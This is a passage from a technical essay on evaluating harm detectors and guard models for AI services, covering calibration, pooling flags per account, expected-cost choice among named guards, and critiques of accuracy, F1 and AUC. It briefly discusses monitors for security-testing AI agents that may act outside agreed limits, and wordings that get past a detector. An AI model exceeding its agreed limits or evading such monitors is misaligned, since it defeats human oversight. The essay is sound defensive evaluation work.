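The gap also covers predictors that are not calibrated. Feng and colleagues assume that users take a stated probability at face value, so a user can lose by trusting an overconfident predictor. If harm actually occurs in a share κ(p) of the items given probability p, and f(p) is the density of stated probabilities, then the formula stays the same except that S(t) becomes

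$$S(t)+\int_0^t \big(p-\kappa(p)\big)f(p)\,dp$$

Suppose A stated a 90% probability of harm with every flag, when the true figure at 0.1% prevalence is 41%. A user who should act only above 85% would act on every flag and be wrong 59% of the time. A predictor that gave every item a probability of 0.1% would serve this user better, and its advantage over the overconfident A is 0.0017, which is more than the correctly labelled A's largest advantage over B. Changing the stated probability from 90% to 41% removes the loss and leaves the flags unchanged.

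A miscalibrated predictor can be better than a calibrated one. In the paper's weather example, it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The other correctly gives 0% or 100% on nearly all days. On the few remaining days, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when the true chance is 49%. The second forecaster is at least as useful in every decision, even though only the first is calibrated.

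The paper also claims that a forecaster who gives 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day does worse in some decisions than one who always gives 50%. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives a gap of zero, and moving a forecast closer to what happens can't hurt a user who acts on it. A forecaster can do worse than the constant 50% by giving slightly more than 50% before every dry day and slightly less before every rainy one. These forecasts are all close to 50%, but a user who acts whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong every day. Feng and colleagues use this case to prove that any measure that tracks the gap reliably must sometimes jump when the stated probabilities hardly change.

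Whether a developer should count miscalibration against a detector depends on who will use the scores. A developer with labelled data can correct the probabilities before comparing ROC curves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) similarly recalibrates people's judgments of cell images before applying the Blackwell order, so that a uniform drop in confidence doesn't count as a change in information. If customers will act on the raw probabilities, the gap with its correction is more relevant. Standard recalibration methods are not a safe substitute for checking that gap. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices, several of these methods made the forecasts less useful on a substantial share of tasks, even when they reduced the average calibration error.

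### Pooling flags over an account

A company can also collect the verdicts on a user's exchanges and act on the whole account. Suppose each account has ten exchanges, all harmful on bad accounts and all harmless on good ones, and a detector's errors on them are independent. If the company acts on an account with at least k flags, and the detector has a false positive rate f, catch rate c and miss rate m per exchange, then the error rates per account are

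$$\text{false positive rate}=\sum_{j=k}^{10}\binom{10}{j}f^j(1-f)^{10-j},\qquad \text{miss rate}=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{10}{j}c^j m^{10-j}$$

| Flags required | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from A | 0.0045% | 0.014% |
| 4 from B | 0.0002% | 0.000008% |
| 3 from A | 0.000012% | 0.16% |
| 5 from B | 0.0000024% | 0.00028% |

Over ten exchanges, flagging an account after four B-flags produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than flagging it after two A-flags. Requiring five B-flags likewise beats requiring three A-flags on both errors. Neither detector was better on both errors for single exchanges, but over ten exchanges B's false alarms rarely accumulate on one harmless account, while A's frequent misses can still keep a misbehaving account below the threshold.

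B is still not better at every false positive rate, because a single flag from A is stronger evidence than a single flag from B. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.001 = 700 for A and 0.95/0.01 = 95 for B. If the false positive rate is limited to about 1.2 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, requiring seven flags from A catches 65% of bad accounts, while the best rule for B catches only about 60%. This exception doesn't matter in practice, because B is better at any false positive rate above about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, or one harmless account in 500 quadrillion.

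Blackwell's 1951 paper asked whether many observations from one experiment could rank above equally many from another when single observations could not be ranked. They can, and Mu and colleagues discuss a simple example. One detector answers "unsure" on half of all items and is always right on the rest. A second always answers and is wrong 10% of the time. If the user guesses whenever the first is unsure, its average error on one item is 25%, compared with 10% for the second, but only the first can catch half of the harmful items with no false alarms. After eleven observations, the first also has the lower average error, at 0.024% compared with 0.030% for a majority vote of the second's answers. With enough observations, the first is better in every decision.

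Mu and colleagues also found when this happens. Their condition uses *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a detector that gives only a verdict, the divergences in the harmful state are

$$R(t)=\frac{1}{t-1}\ln\!\left[c^{\,t}f^{\,1-t}+m^{\,t}(1-f)^{1-t}\right],\qquad t>0,\ t\neq 1$$

and those in the harmless state come from swapping the two distributions. Leaving aside certain borderline pairs, and as long as no observation is conclusive, one detector eventually ranks above the other if and only if its divergences are higher for every t in both states. As t grows, R(t) approaches the logarithm of the strongest evidence that one verdict can give. For evidence of harm, that is 6.6 for A and 4.6 for B. For evidence of harmlessness, it is 1.2 for A and 3.0 for B. So neither detector will ever rank above the other, however many exchanges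 the company pools. The same condition determines whether some independent extra source of information could make one rank above the other, so that cannot settle the matter either.

Two weaker comparisons are more useful here. Mu and colleagues define a *dominance ratio*, the smallest ratio between the two detectors' divergences. By this measure, each verdict from B is worth at least 0.70 verdicts from A in large samples, whatever the decision, and each verdict from A is worth at least 0.40 from B. They also describe an older criterion by Moscarini and Smith, which covers only decisions with finitely many options and lets the required number of observations depend on the decision. It ranks experiments by an index that is roughly the factor by which each further observation multiplies the chance of error. The index is 0.31 for B and 0.53 for A, so B is better for any such decision once there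 are enough observations.

One detector may need many observations before it fully dominates another. Mu and colleagues prove that 8b²/η³ observations are enough when their condition holds, where b limits the logarithm of the likelihood ratios and η measures how clearly the detectors differ. With invented values of b = 5 and η = 0.1, this comes to 200,000 exchanges per account, though they say the bound is far from tight. In the short run, adding observations can also remove dominance. In one of their examples, two observations from one experiment rank above two from another, but three do not rank above three.

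### When exchanges are not independent

These results all assume independent errors, but exchanges on one account come from the same person and often concern the same subject. A toxicologist who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more. Suppose B flags half of the exchanges on 0.1% of harmless accounts and slightly under 1% on the rest, keeping its overall false positive rate at 1%. The four-flag rule then has a false positive rate of 0.083%, about 400 times the earlier figure. Requiring eight B-flags lowers this to 0.0055% but misses 1.2% of bad accounts. If A's errors remained independent, its two-flag rule would have lower rates of both errors than B's eight-flag rule.

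Misses can cluster in the same way. If 1% of bad accounts use a wording that always gets past B, the four-flag rule misses at least 1% of bad accounts, instead of 0.000008%. Bad accounts may also contain mostly harmless exchanges. If one exchange in ten is harmful, the rule would catch about one bad account in 13,000, even if all errors were independent.

Mu and colleagues cite work by Hellman and Lehrer that extends the Moscarini–Smith criterion to Markov sequences, in which each observation may depend on the one before. A user's profession or favourite wording creates a more persistent dependence, because it can affect every exchange on the account. A developer who wants to pool flags should therefore measure error rates on whole accounts, since rates calculated from single exchanges can be wrong by factors of hundreds or more.

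## Choosing by expected cost

Neither A nor B is better for every user. A developer who can estimate how common harm is, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, can use those estimates to choose the detector with the lower expected cost.

### From error rates to a cost

Write π for the prevalence, f for the false positive rate and m for the miss rate. Let one false alarm cost c<sub>F</sub> and one miss cost c<sub>M</sub>. A share 1 − π of items is harmless, and the detector flags a share f of those. A share π is harmful, and it misses a share m of those. The average cost per item is therefore

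$$(1-\pi)\,f\,c_F + \pi\,m\,c_M$$

Provost and Fawcett use the same formula. They assign zero cost to correct decisions and include any benefit lost through an error in that error's cost.

Only the relative size of the two costs affects the choice. Dividing the formula by (1 − π)c<sub>F</sub>, which is the same for every detector, gives

$$f + \lambda m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_M}{c_F}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

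The *miss weight*, λ, is the *cost ratio* (the number of false alarms that do as much damage as one miss) multiplied by the odds that an item is harmful. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and one request in a thousand is harmful, λ is 100/999, or about 0.1. Detector A then scores 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.031 and detector B scores 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015, so B's expected cost is about half of A's.

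Two detectors cost the same when f<sub>1</sub> + λm<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>2</sub> + λm<sub>2</sub>, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{f_2-f_1}{m_1-m_2}$$

For A and B this is 0.009/0.25 = 0.036, which at a prevalence of 0.1% corresponds to a cost ratio of 36, the *break-even ratio*. B raises 36 more false alarms than A for each extra catch, so B is the better choice if a miss is worse than 36 false alarms. The table gives the total cost for a million requests, counting each false alarm as 1.

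| Cost of one miss | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,999 | 10,490 |
| 36 | 11,799 | 11,790 |
| 100 | 30,999 | 14,990 |

Uncertainty about the cost ratio matters least near the break-even point, where the wrong choice adds little to the expected cost. Choosing A instead of B raises the expected cost by only 8% at a ratio of 40, but doubles it at a ratio of 100.

The formula adds up costs as if the ten-thousandth false alarm did as much damage as the first. That may not hold when people read the flags. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that test computer security, a miss means that the agent carries out an action outside the agreed limits. A false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for approval, but many of them risk "approval fatigue". Nine in ten of the flags in B's long queue are wrong. Suppose its reviewers mistakenly approve 27%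 of the harmful requests in the queue, while A's reviewers approve none. B then stops fewer harmful requests than A and still raises more false alarms, so A is better at any cost ratio.

False alarms also cause problems beyond adding to reviewers' workload. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployments that false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and increase maintenance costs.

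### Equal-cost lines on the ROC plot

On a plot of catch rate against false positive rate, all operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. If K is the value of f + λm and t = 1 − m is the catch rate, then

$$t = \frac{f}{\lambda} + 1 - \frac{K}{\lambda}$$

Points with the same expected cost lie on a line with slope 1/λ, and lines further up and to the left have a lower cost. Provost and Fawcett call these *iso-performance lines*. In their example, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If both errors cost the same, λ is 0.2 and the lines have a slope of 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, λ is 5 and the slope is 1/5.

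You can find the detector with the lowest expected cost by drawing a line with slope 1/λ and sliding it towards the upper left for as long as it still touches an available operating point. The last point it touches is the best choice, and is always a corner of the convex hull (or two corners at once, at a break-even point). The line through A and B has a slope of 0.25/0.009, or about 28. If the sliding line is steeper than this, which means a smaller λ, the last point it touches is A, and if it is flatter, the last point is B.

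Sameni uses the same lines to find which operating points keep a developer within a fixed budget for errors. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit, a miss counts as 100, and the budget is 20,000 units for a million requests, 0.1% of them harmful. The limit is then a line that starts at a catch rate of 80% when the false positive rate is zero, and rises by about one percentage point for every 0.1 points of false positive rate. Detector B is above the line and so within budget, since it needs a catch rate of 90% and has 95%. Detector A needs 81% but has only 70%, so it exceeds the budget.

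### The cheapest of the four guards

The four guards that Hu tested had false positive rates between 3.8% and 18.7% and miss rates between 10.9% and 50.2%. When the options also include running no filter and flagging everything, the break-even formula gives the following ranges.

| Cheapest option | Miss weight λ | Cost ratio at 0.1% prevalence | Cost ratio at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | below 0.073 | below 73 | below 0.84 |
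| Llama Guard 3 | 0.073 to 0.35 | 73 to 351 | 0.84 to 4.0 |
| WildGuard | 0.35 to 8.0 | 351 to 8,000 | 4.0 to 92 |
| Flag everything | above 8.0 | above 8,000 | above 92 |

The first boundary, for example, is 0.048/(1 − 0.345) = 0.073, because Llama Guard 3 adds 4.8 points of false positives to an unfiltered service and removes 65.5 points of misses. ShieldGemma and Aegis never have the lowest expected cost because neither is on the hull. At λ = 0.073, though, ShieldGemma's expected cost is only 2% higher than that of Llama Guard 3 or no filter.

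Flagging everything corresponds to decisions that companies can make, such as not offering a service or having a person read every request.

The prevalence affects λ as much as the costs do, and it may be no better known. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harm, cites work from 2023 and 2024 to put malicious queries at roughly 8% of those in real deployments. Annotators found 0.23% in the chat logs used for the Taiwanese filter. If a developer is certain that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a prevalence of 0.23% makes λ 0.23, and Llama Guard 3 has the lowest expected cost. At 8%, λ is 8.7, and flagging everything has the lowest expected cost. Part of the gap presumably comes from different definitions of harm, so the developer has to use the same definition for the prevalence and the cost ratio.

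The false positive rates in this calculation are probably too high for ordinary traffic, because Hu's harmless items include prompts that their makers chose because they sound dangerous. If each guard's false positive rate on real traffic were a tenth of the measured one, Llama Guard 3 would be worth running at 0.1% prevalence once a miss was more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and WildGuard would become the better choice at about 35 times. The upper limit for WildGuard would rise slightly, to about 9,000.

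### A comparison without the "no filter" option

Hu also translates error rates into costs, using

$$R = (1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate} + \pi\times\text{cost ratio}\times\text{miss rate}$$

Dividing this by 1 − π gives f + λm, so both formulas rank detectors in the same order. Hu uses λ for the cost ratio alone, which is only one factor of λ here. Hu finds that, among the general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest expected cost when the two errors have equal weight and in most other conditions. OLMo-2-7B is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful, and Gemma-2-9B is preferable only when harmful content is common and misses are weighted heavily.

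The recommendation of OLMo no longer holds if running no filter is an option. On Hu's averages over all seven datasets, OLMo has a false positive rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%. It has the lowest expected cost of the six models when λ is below about 0.19. But it has a lower expected cost than no filter only when λ is above 0.21 (0.098/0.459), and at those values Qwen2.5-32B has a lower expected cost than either. If 1% of content is harmful and the two errors have the same cost, OLMo's expected cost is about ten times that of running no filter.

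The 5% limit also depends on the cost ratio. At a prevalence of 5% and a cost ratio of 10, λ is 0.53, and OLMo's expected cost is 65% higher than Qwen2.5-32B's.

Gemma's range shrinks for a similar reason. Gemma has a lower expected cost than Qwen2.5-32B once λ reaches 7.2, but flagging everything has a lower expected cost than either once λ exceeds 9.7. With a cost ratio of 10, Gemma is the best choice only if 42% to 49% of content is harmful. This range depends entirely on a 1.2-point difference in miss rate between Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B.

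Hu tested some further models for reference and left them out of the ranking. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, dominates OLMo, with a false positive rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9%. If it is included, it has the lowest expected cost for λ between 0.076 and 0.80. That range includes the conditions where a low false positive rate matters most but some filter is still worth running. Which detector has the lowest expected cost always depends on the alternatives being compared, and those should include running no filter at all.

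### Two Gemini models that swap places

Changing only the weights given to each type of error can reverse a ranking. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their probes for detecting cyberattack requests with full language models that judged each prompt, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The study used nine test sets. Two hold ordinary coding requests, either short or padded with whole codebases to an average of more than 900,000 tokens (pieces of words). Two hold "hard negatives", the researchers' term for harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The other five hold attacks. In the table, the first four rows give false positive rates and the last five give miss rates.

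| Test set | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: short coding requests | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Ordinary: coding requests with long codebases | 0.74% | 0.25% |
| Hard harmless: short security requests | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Hard harmless: security conversations | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Attack: short requests | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attack: requests placed among long codebases | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Attack: conversations that turn malicious | 13.51% | 20.85% |
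| Attack: known jailbreak techniques | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Attack: requests rewritten as stories | 20.65% | 33.87% |

Pro has fewer false alarms on all four harmless sets, and Flash has fewer misses on all five attack sets. Which one ranks higher therefore depends on how heavily false alarms and misses are weighted.

Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 5, false alarms on hard harmless cases a weight of 2 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary requests but could accept some on security requests. They also gave the reason that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning attacks. With these weights, Flash has a total error of 2.04% and Pro has 2.21%, a gap small enough for sampling error to matter.

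An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1. The researchers changed this because the resulting probes missed far too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. With weights of 1:2:50, Pro has a total error of 0.94% and Flash has 1.32%. Flash and Pro give verdicts without an adjustable threshold, so changing the weights did not change the errors either model made.

The printed totals depend on one more choice. The formula in the paper seems to give every test set its own weight, which would count the misses five times and each kind of false alarm twice. That doesn't reproduce the totals. They come out only after averaging the error rates within each of the three groups and then weighting the three averages. For Flash, the averages are 11.5% for misses, 16.9% for hard harmless cases and 0.495% for ordinary traffic, so

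$$\frac{5\times 11.5 + 2\times 16.9 + 50\times 0.495}{57} = 2.04$$

| Weights | Flash, by group | Pro, by group | Flash, by test set | Pro, by test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:2:50 | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.14% | 4.16% |
| 1:2:50 | 1.32% | 0.94% | 1.60% | 1.44% |

Flash overtakes Pro when the weight on misses exceeds 3.7 if results are averaged by group, or 1.5 if they are averaged by test set. With a weight of 2 or 3, the choice of model therefore depends on the averaging method, which few readers would think to check.

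Probes gain more from a change of weights because their thresholds can be adjusted to suit the new weights. With a weight of 5 on misses, the probe the researchers selected for further study scores 2.64%, behind both Flash and Pro. With a weight of 1 and a new threshold, it scores 0.88% and beats both. At the old threshold, it would have scored about 1.6% and remained behind both models. However, the new threshold raises its miss rate on attacks rewritten as stories from 42% to 70%.

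The weights combine the cost of each error with how common each kind of request is. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is an attack and that 1% of harmless requests are security work. Weights of 5:2:50 then mean that a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms on ordinary requests, or 25 on security requests. A false alarm on a security request therefore counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary request, although the researchers meant to be more tolerant of it. The weights match that intention only if security work makes up more than about 3.8% of harmless traffic. Setting the costs and traffic shares separately, then multiplying them, would make such a mismatch easier to spot.

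The same project used a third set of weights when the researchers had AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, look for better probe designs. They scored each design by the largest of several weighted error rates instead of an average, giving misses a weight of 4 and false alarms on short ordinary requests a weight of 200. They explain that they ran this search before settling on the final measure.

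### If nobody can state the costs

All of this needs a cost ratio, and it is fair to object that nobody can assign a number to the harm of a catastrophe. Even the costs of everyday errors are hard to find. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, describes the gain from a correct positive decision and the loss from a false one as unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Provost and Fawcett likewise observe that costs and class shares are seldom known precisely and often change.

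However, a developer rarely needs to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, WildGuard is the best choice of the four guards whether a miss is as bad as 400 false alarms or 7,000, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 17 could still choose the same guard.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in dollars. It considers a monitor for mistakes in a language model's drafts to customers, and assumes that 2% of drafts contain one. A mistake that reaches the customer costs $50, and an unnecessary check by a senior employee costs $0.42. Without a monitor, the expected cost is $1,000 per 1,000 queries, and with the best monitor tested it is $8.96. The $50 is only an assumption, but the paper also calculates that the monitor would pay for itself if a missed mistake cost as little as $0.05. The assumed price could be a thousand times too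 high without changing the decision to use a monitor. (It could still change which monitor is best.)

Medical researchers sometimes fix a range of cost ratios before they look at the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers ratios from about 2.3 to 19 for the cost of a missed cancer relative to that of an unnecessary referral to an expert. Over most of that range, its model did better on the test data than referring every sample or none.

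Any choice between detectors implies a ratio, even if nobody names one. A company that picks A over B at 0.1% prevalence acts as if a miss were no worse than 36 false alarms. If it picks Llama Guard 3 from the four guards, it acts as if the ratio were between 73 and 351. It may have made that choice by capping the false positive rate at 5%, without weighing misses against false alarms, but the effect on users and victims is the same as if it had used such a ratio.

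*Extensions to decision curve analysis* shows how to recover such a ratio from a person's willingness to act. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at a 20% risk are 80 to 20. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a reviewer to see every request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a wasted review. At 0.1% prevalence, that developer should prefer B to A. Many people would find it easier to choose a threshold for review than to say directly how many times worse a miss is than a wasted review.

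The company may not actually weigh errors by the implied ratio. It may have picked A because it has only enough staff to review 5,000 flags per million requests, and B raises 10,940. If a miss is in fact as bad as 100 false alarms, choosing A because of the staffing limit adds about 16,000 units of expected cost per million requests, which the company can compare with the price of hiring more reviewers.

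This reply is weakest for catastrophes, the cases that prompted the objection. The expected cost of a miss is then a tiny probability times an enormous harm. Suppose a false alarm does $1 of damage, and a missed request might contribute to a disaster that does $10 billion. Nobody can measure how often a missed request would contribute to such a disaster.

| Chance that a miss leads to disaster | Cost ratio | Cheapest option at 0.1% prevalence |
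|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | Llama Guard 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | WildGuard |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | Flag everything |

A hundredfold range for this probability isn't unreasonably wide, yet values within it lead to three different decisions. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion also has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, though a society might reasonably pay much more than $10,000 to avoid the disaster. A developer can at least use separate detectors and miss weights for extreme and ordinary harms, such as requests for help with a biological weapon and requests for insults. An extreme weight for the first then doesn't force the developer to block everything that looks like the second.

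People can also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In medicine, *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for treatment. A patient can often act on their own threshold, but a filter on a public chatbot applies one policy to everyone. If the company believes a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and its critics say 1,000, the company should choose Llama Guard 3 and the critics would choose WildGuard. Their choice depends only on whether a miss is worse than 351 false alarms, which the calculation can't determine. *ScopeJudge* leaves part of that decision to its readers by recommending two operating points instead of the one with the best overall score. One keeps the catch rate high at low cost, and the other pushes the catch rate as high as possible before precision drops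 sharply. Offering a choice works when the customer who chooses also bears the consequences.

The harm from a filter's errors often falls on people other than the company that chose it. A false alarm mostly harms the refused user, while the victims of a missed cyberattack may never have used the service. If a company bears the full cost of its false alarms, because annoyed users leave, but only a tenth of the harm from its misses, its ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is a tenth of society's. At 0.1% prevalence and a ratio of 1,000 for society, the company would save money by choosing Llama Guard 3, although WildGuard would have a lower total cost to society.

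False alarms are also unevenly spread among users. Kramár and colleagues found that Flash flagged harmless security requests about 34 times as often as ordinary ones, and Pro about 44 times as often. People who defend computer systems would therefore be refused far more often than other programmers. Expected cost adds their losses to everyone else's, so a policy can have the lowest total and still put most of the burden on one profession. Choosing a value of λ does not settle whether that is fair.

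## What single-number scores assume about costs

Papers on guard models rarely state a cost ratio. They rank detectors by a single score, such as accuracy or F1, and a reader who picks the top detector accepts the relative weight that the score's formula gives to misses and false alarms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that an evaluation should instead model the costs of the decisions people will use the classifier to make. They had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common score for binary classifiers at the machine-learning and fairness conferences, where more than half of the papers reported it. At the health conference, the most common score was the area under the ROC curve. The Brier score and log loss, which average over a range of costs, appeared in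 fewer than 15% of papers.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

These three scores describe a detector at one threshold. With false positive rate f, miss rate m, catch rate t = 1 − m and prevalence π,

$$\text{accuracy}=1-(1-\pi)f-\pi m,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{f+m}{2}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{catch rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{catch rate}}=\frac{2t}{1+t+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}f}$$

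The last form follows from a general formula that Sameni gives. The table applies all three to detectors A and B and to running no filter.

| Score | Prevalence | A | B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 85% | 97% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 0.1% | 99.87% | 99.00% | 99.90% |
| Balanced accuracy | any | 85% | 97% | 50% |
| F1 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0 |

Accuracy gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm (a cost ratio of 1) and depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set. When that share is small, running no filter can get the highest accuracy. Few developers would accept this choice for dangerous requests, but it is correct if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

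Balanced accuracy sets the miss weight λ to 1, so the implied cost ratio is the number of harmless items per harmful one. At 0.1% prevalence, a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. If harmful requests became ten times rarer, a miss would count as much as about 10,000, although each miss would do the same damage. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) give a similar example from credit-card fraud, where 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one imply a cost ratio of 1,000. Their example concerns the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between catch rate and false positive rate at any threshold, which equals twice the best balanced accuracy, minus one. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) considers both equal costs and costs inversely proportional to class size almost certainly inappropriate,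 because analysts choose them for convenience rather than by thinking about the errors.

The number of false alarms that F1 treats as equal to one miss varies with the score. F1 stays the same when a detector makes one extra catch and (2 − F1)/F1 extra false alarms. That is about 1.1 extra false alarms at an F1 of 0.97, 2.9 at 0.52 and 12 at 0.16, so a miss counts for more, relative to a false alarm, when the detector's F1 is lower. At 0.1% prevalence, B raises 36 extra false alarms for each extra catch, far more than any of these, so A has the higher F1. B has the higher F1 only when more than about 2.4% of items are harmful.

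The general version of the score, F<sub>β</sub>, gives the catch rate more weight when β is above 1. One extra catch is worth (1 + β² − F<sub>β</sub>)/F<sub>β</sub> false alarms, or about 5 for a detector with an F<sub>2</sub> of 0.8. That weight is still low for a filter against serious harm. A detector that never flags anything has an F1 of zero, the lowest possible score, so F1 can't be used to tell whether a filter does more damage than having no filter.

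### F1 in guard papers

Two filters can have nearly the same F1 score but very different false alarm rates. Chu and colleagues trained one version of their Taiwanese filter on data with the natural share of unsafe prompts and another on balanced data. The two have F1 scores of 0.965 and 0.962, but false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.9%. The test set has 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones, so the first version made one false alarm and eight misses, and the second made five of each.

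That test set is 20% unsafe. At the 0.23% unsafe rate found in the real chat logs, the same error rates would give F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.32. The second version would still be the better choice if a miss were worse than about 145 false alarms. These estimates are very imprecise because the two versions produced only one and five false alarms. Chu and colleagues report the false positive rate alongside F1, which makes this calculation possible.

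Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compare their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others. They report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 to reflect performance in use, noting that developers often don't know the prevalence needed to tune the threshold. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve because it covers all thresholds. LLaDA-Guard has the highest average F1 (0.849, against 0.828 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard), but Qwen3Guard has the larger area (0.941 against 0.927).

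If a detector's probabilities are correct, a threshold of 0.5 is the best choice only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they aren't correct, the F1 at 0.5 may reflect the choice of threshold more than the quality of the detector. On one dataset, the smallest ShieldGemma model has an F1 of only 0.26, although the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.91. An area that large requires a precision of about 0.70 or more at some catch rate above 70%, so some other threshold must give an F1 of roughly 0.70 or more.

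WildGuard's average F1 of 0.848 is practically the same as LLaDA-Guard's. But on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful (one asks how to kill a mosquito), WildGuard flags 23% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. A developer whose users often ask such questions would learn more from this comparison than from their F1 scores.

### Areas under curves

The area under the ROC curve, usually shortened to AUC, is the average catch rate when every false positive rate from 0% to 100% counts equally. It is also the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision when every catch rate counts equally:

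$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 t\,df,\qquad \text{AUPRC}=\int_0^1 \text{precision}\;dt$$

Neither AUC nor AUPRC includes an explicit cost for errors. Unlike AUC, AUPRC depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the test set. A detector that scores items at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC values from test sets with different prevalences aren't comparable.

The two detectors with crossing ROC curves show how much the choice of score matters.

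| Score | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC at 50% prevalence | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC at 0.1% prevalence | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Catch rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | 14% | 38% |

The detectors' curves cross at a false positive rate of 6.7%. The second detector's lead below that rate adds only about 0.005 to the area under its curve, while the first detector's lead above it adds about 0.059. Most of the first detector's lead is useless to a service with a million requests, where a false positive rate of 20% means about 200,000 false alarms. Hand points out that crossings are likely when detectors are similar in quality, as they often are when developers improve them in small steps.

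At 0.1% prevalence, AUPRC ranks this pair correctly for a blocking filter, but on a balanced test set it again ranks the first detector higher.

### The dispute over AUC

Hand's main objection to AUC applies even when the curves don't cross. Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so that the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c. A developer who knows c and has correct probabilities should flag everything above c. A developer who doesn't know c could instead average the lowest achievable cost over a range of plausible values. Hand proved that AUC amounts to such an average. In the notation of Flores and colleagues, for correct probabilities s,

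$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(s)]}{2\pi(1-\pi)},\qquad R(c)=c(1-\pi)f+(1-c)\pi m$$

where f and m are the error rates at threshold c. The values of c in this average come from the detector's own scores. Two detectors with different scores are therefore judged under different assumptions about costs, although the harm from a miss has nothing to do with which detector let it through. Hand calls AUC "fundamentally incoherent" for this reason.

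For the crossing pair, suppose half of all items are harmful and each score is converted to the true probability of harm. The second detector never gives a probability below 15%, because none of its scores is strong evidence that an item is harmless. Its AUC therefore gives no weight to cost ratios above about 5.7, while the first detector's AUC gives them 29% of the weight.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since many users know nothing of ROC curves, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. Suppose instead that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item. The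 expected cost, scaled so that each error costs 1 when the two costs are equal, is then

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

If the distribution of costs is the same for every detector, a higher AUC always means a lower expected cost. AUC's use as a measure of ranking isn't in dispute, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

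The reply gives AUC a consistent meaning, but one of little use for choosing a filter, because it assumes that someone picks the threshold without regard to costs. On a balanced test set, even a detector that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one would have an expected loss of 0.25, because some thresholds would be badly chosen. A developer who intends to set the threshold carefully is in the situation Hand describes. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) generalised this result by connecting several scores to different ways of choosing a threshold. They recommend comparing expected losses under the method that fits what the user knows about costs and prevalence.

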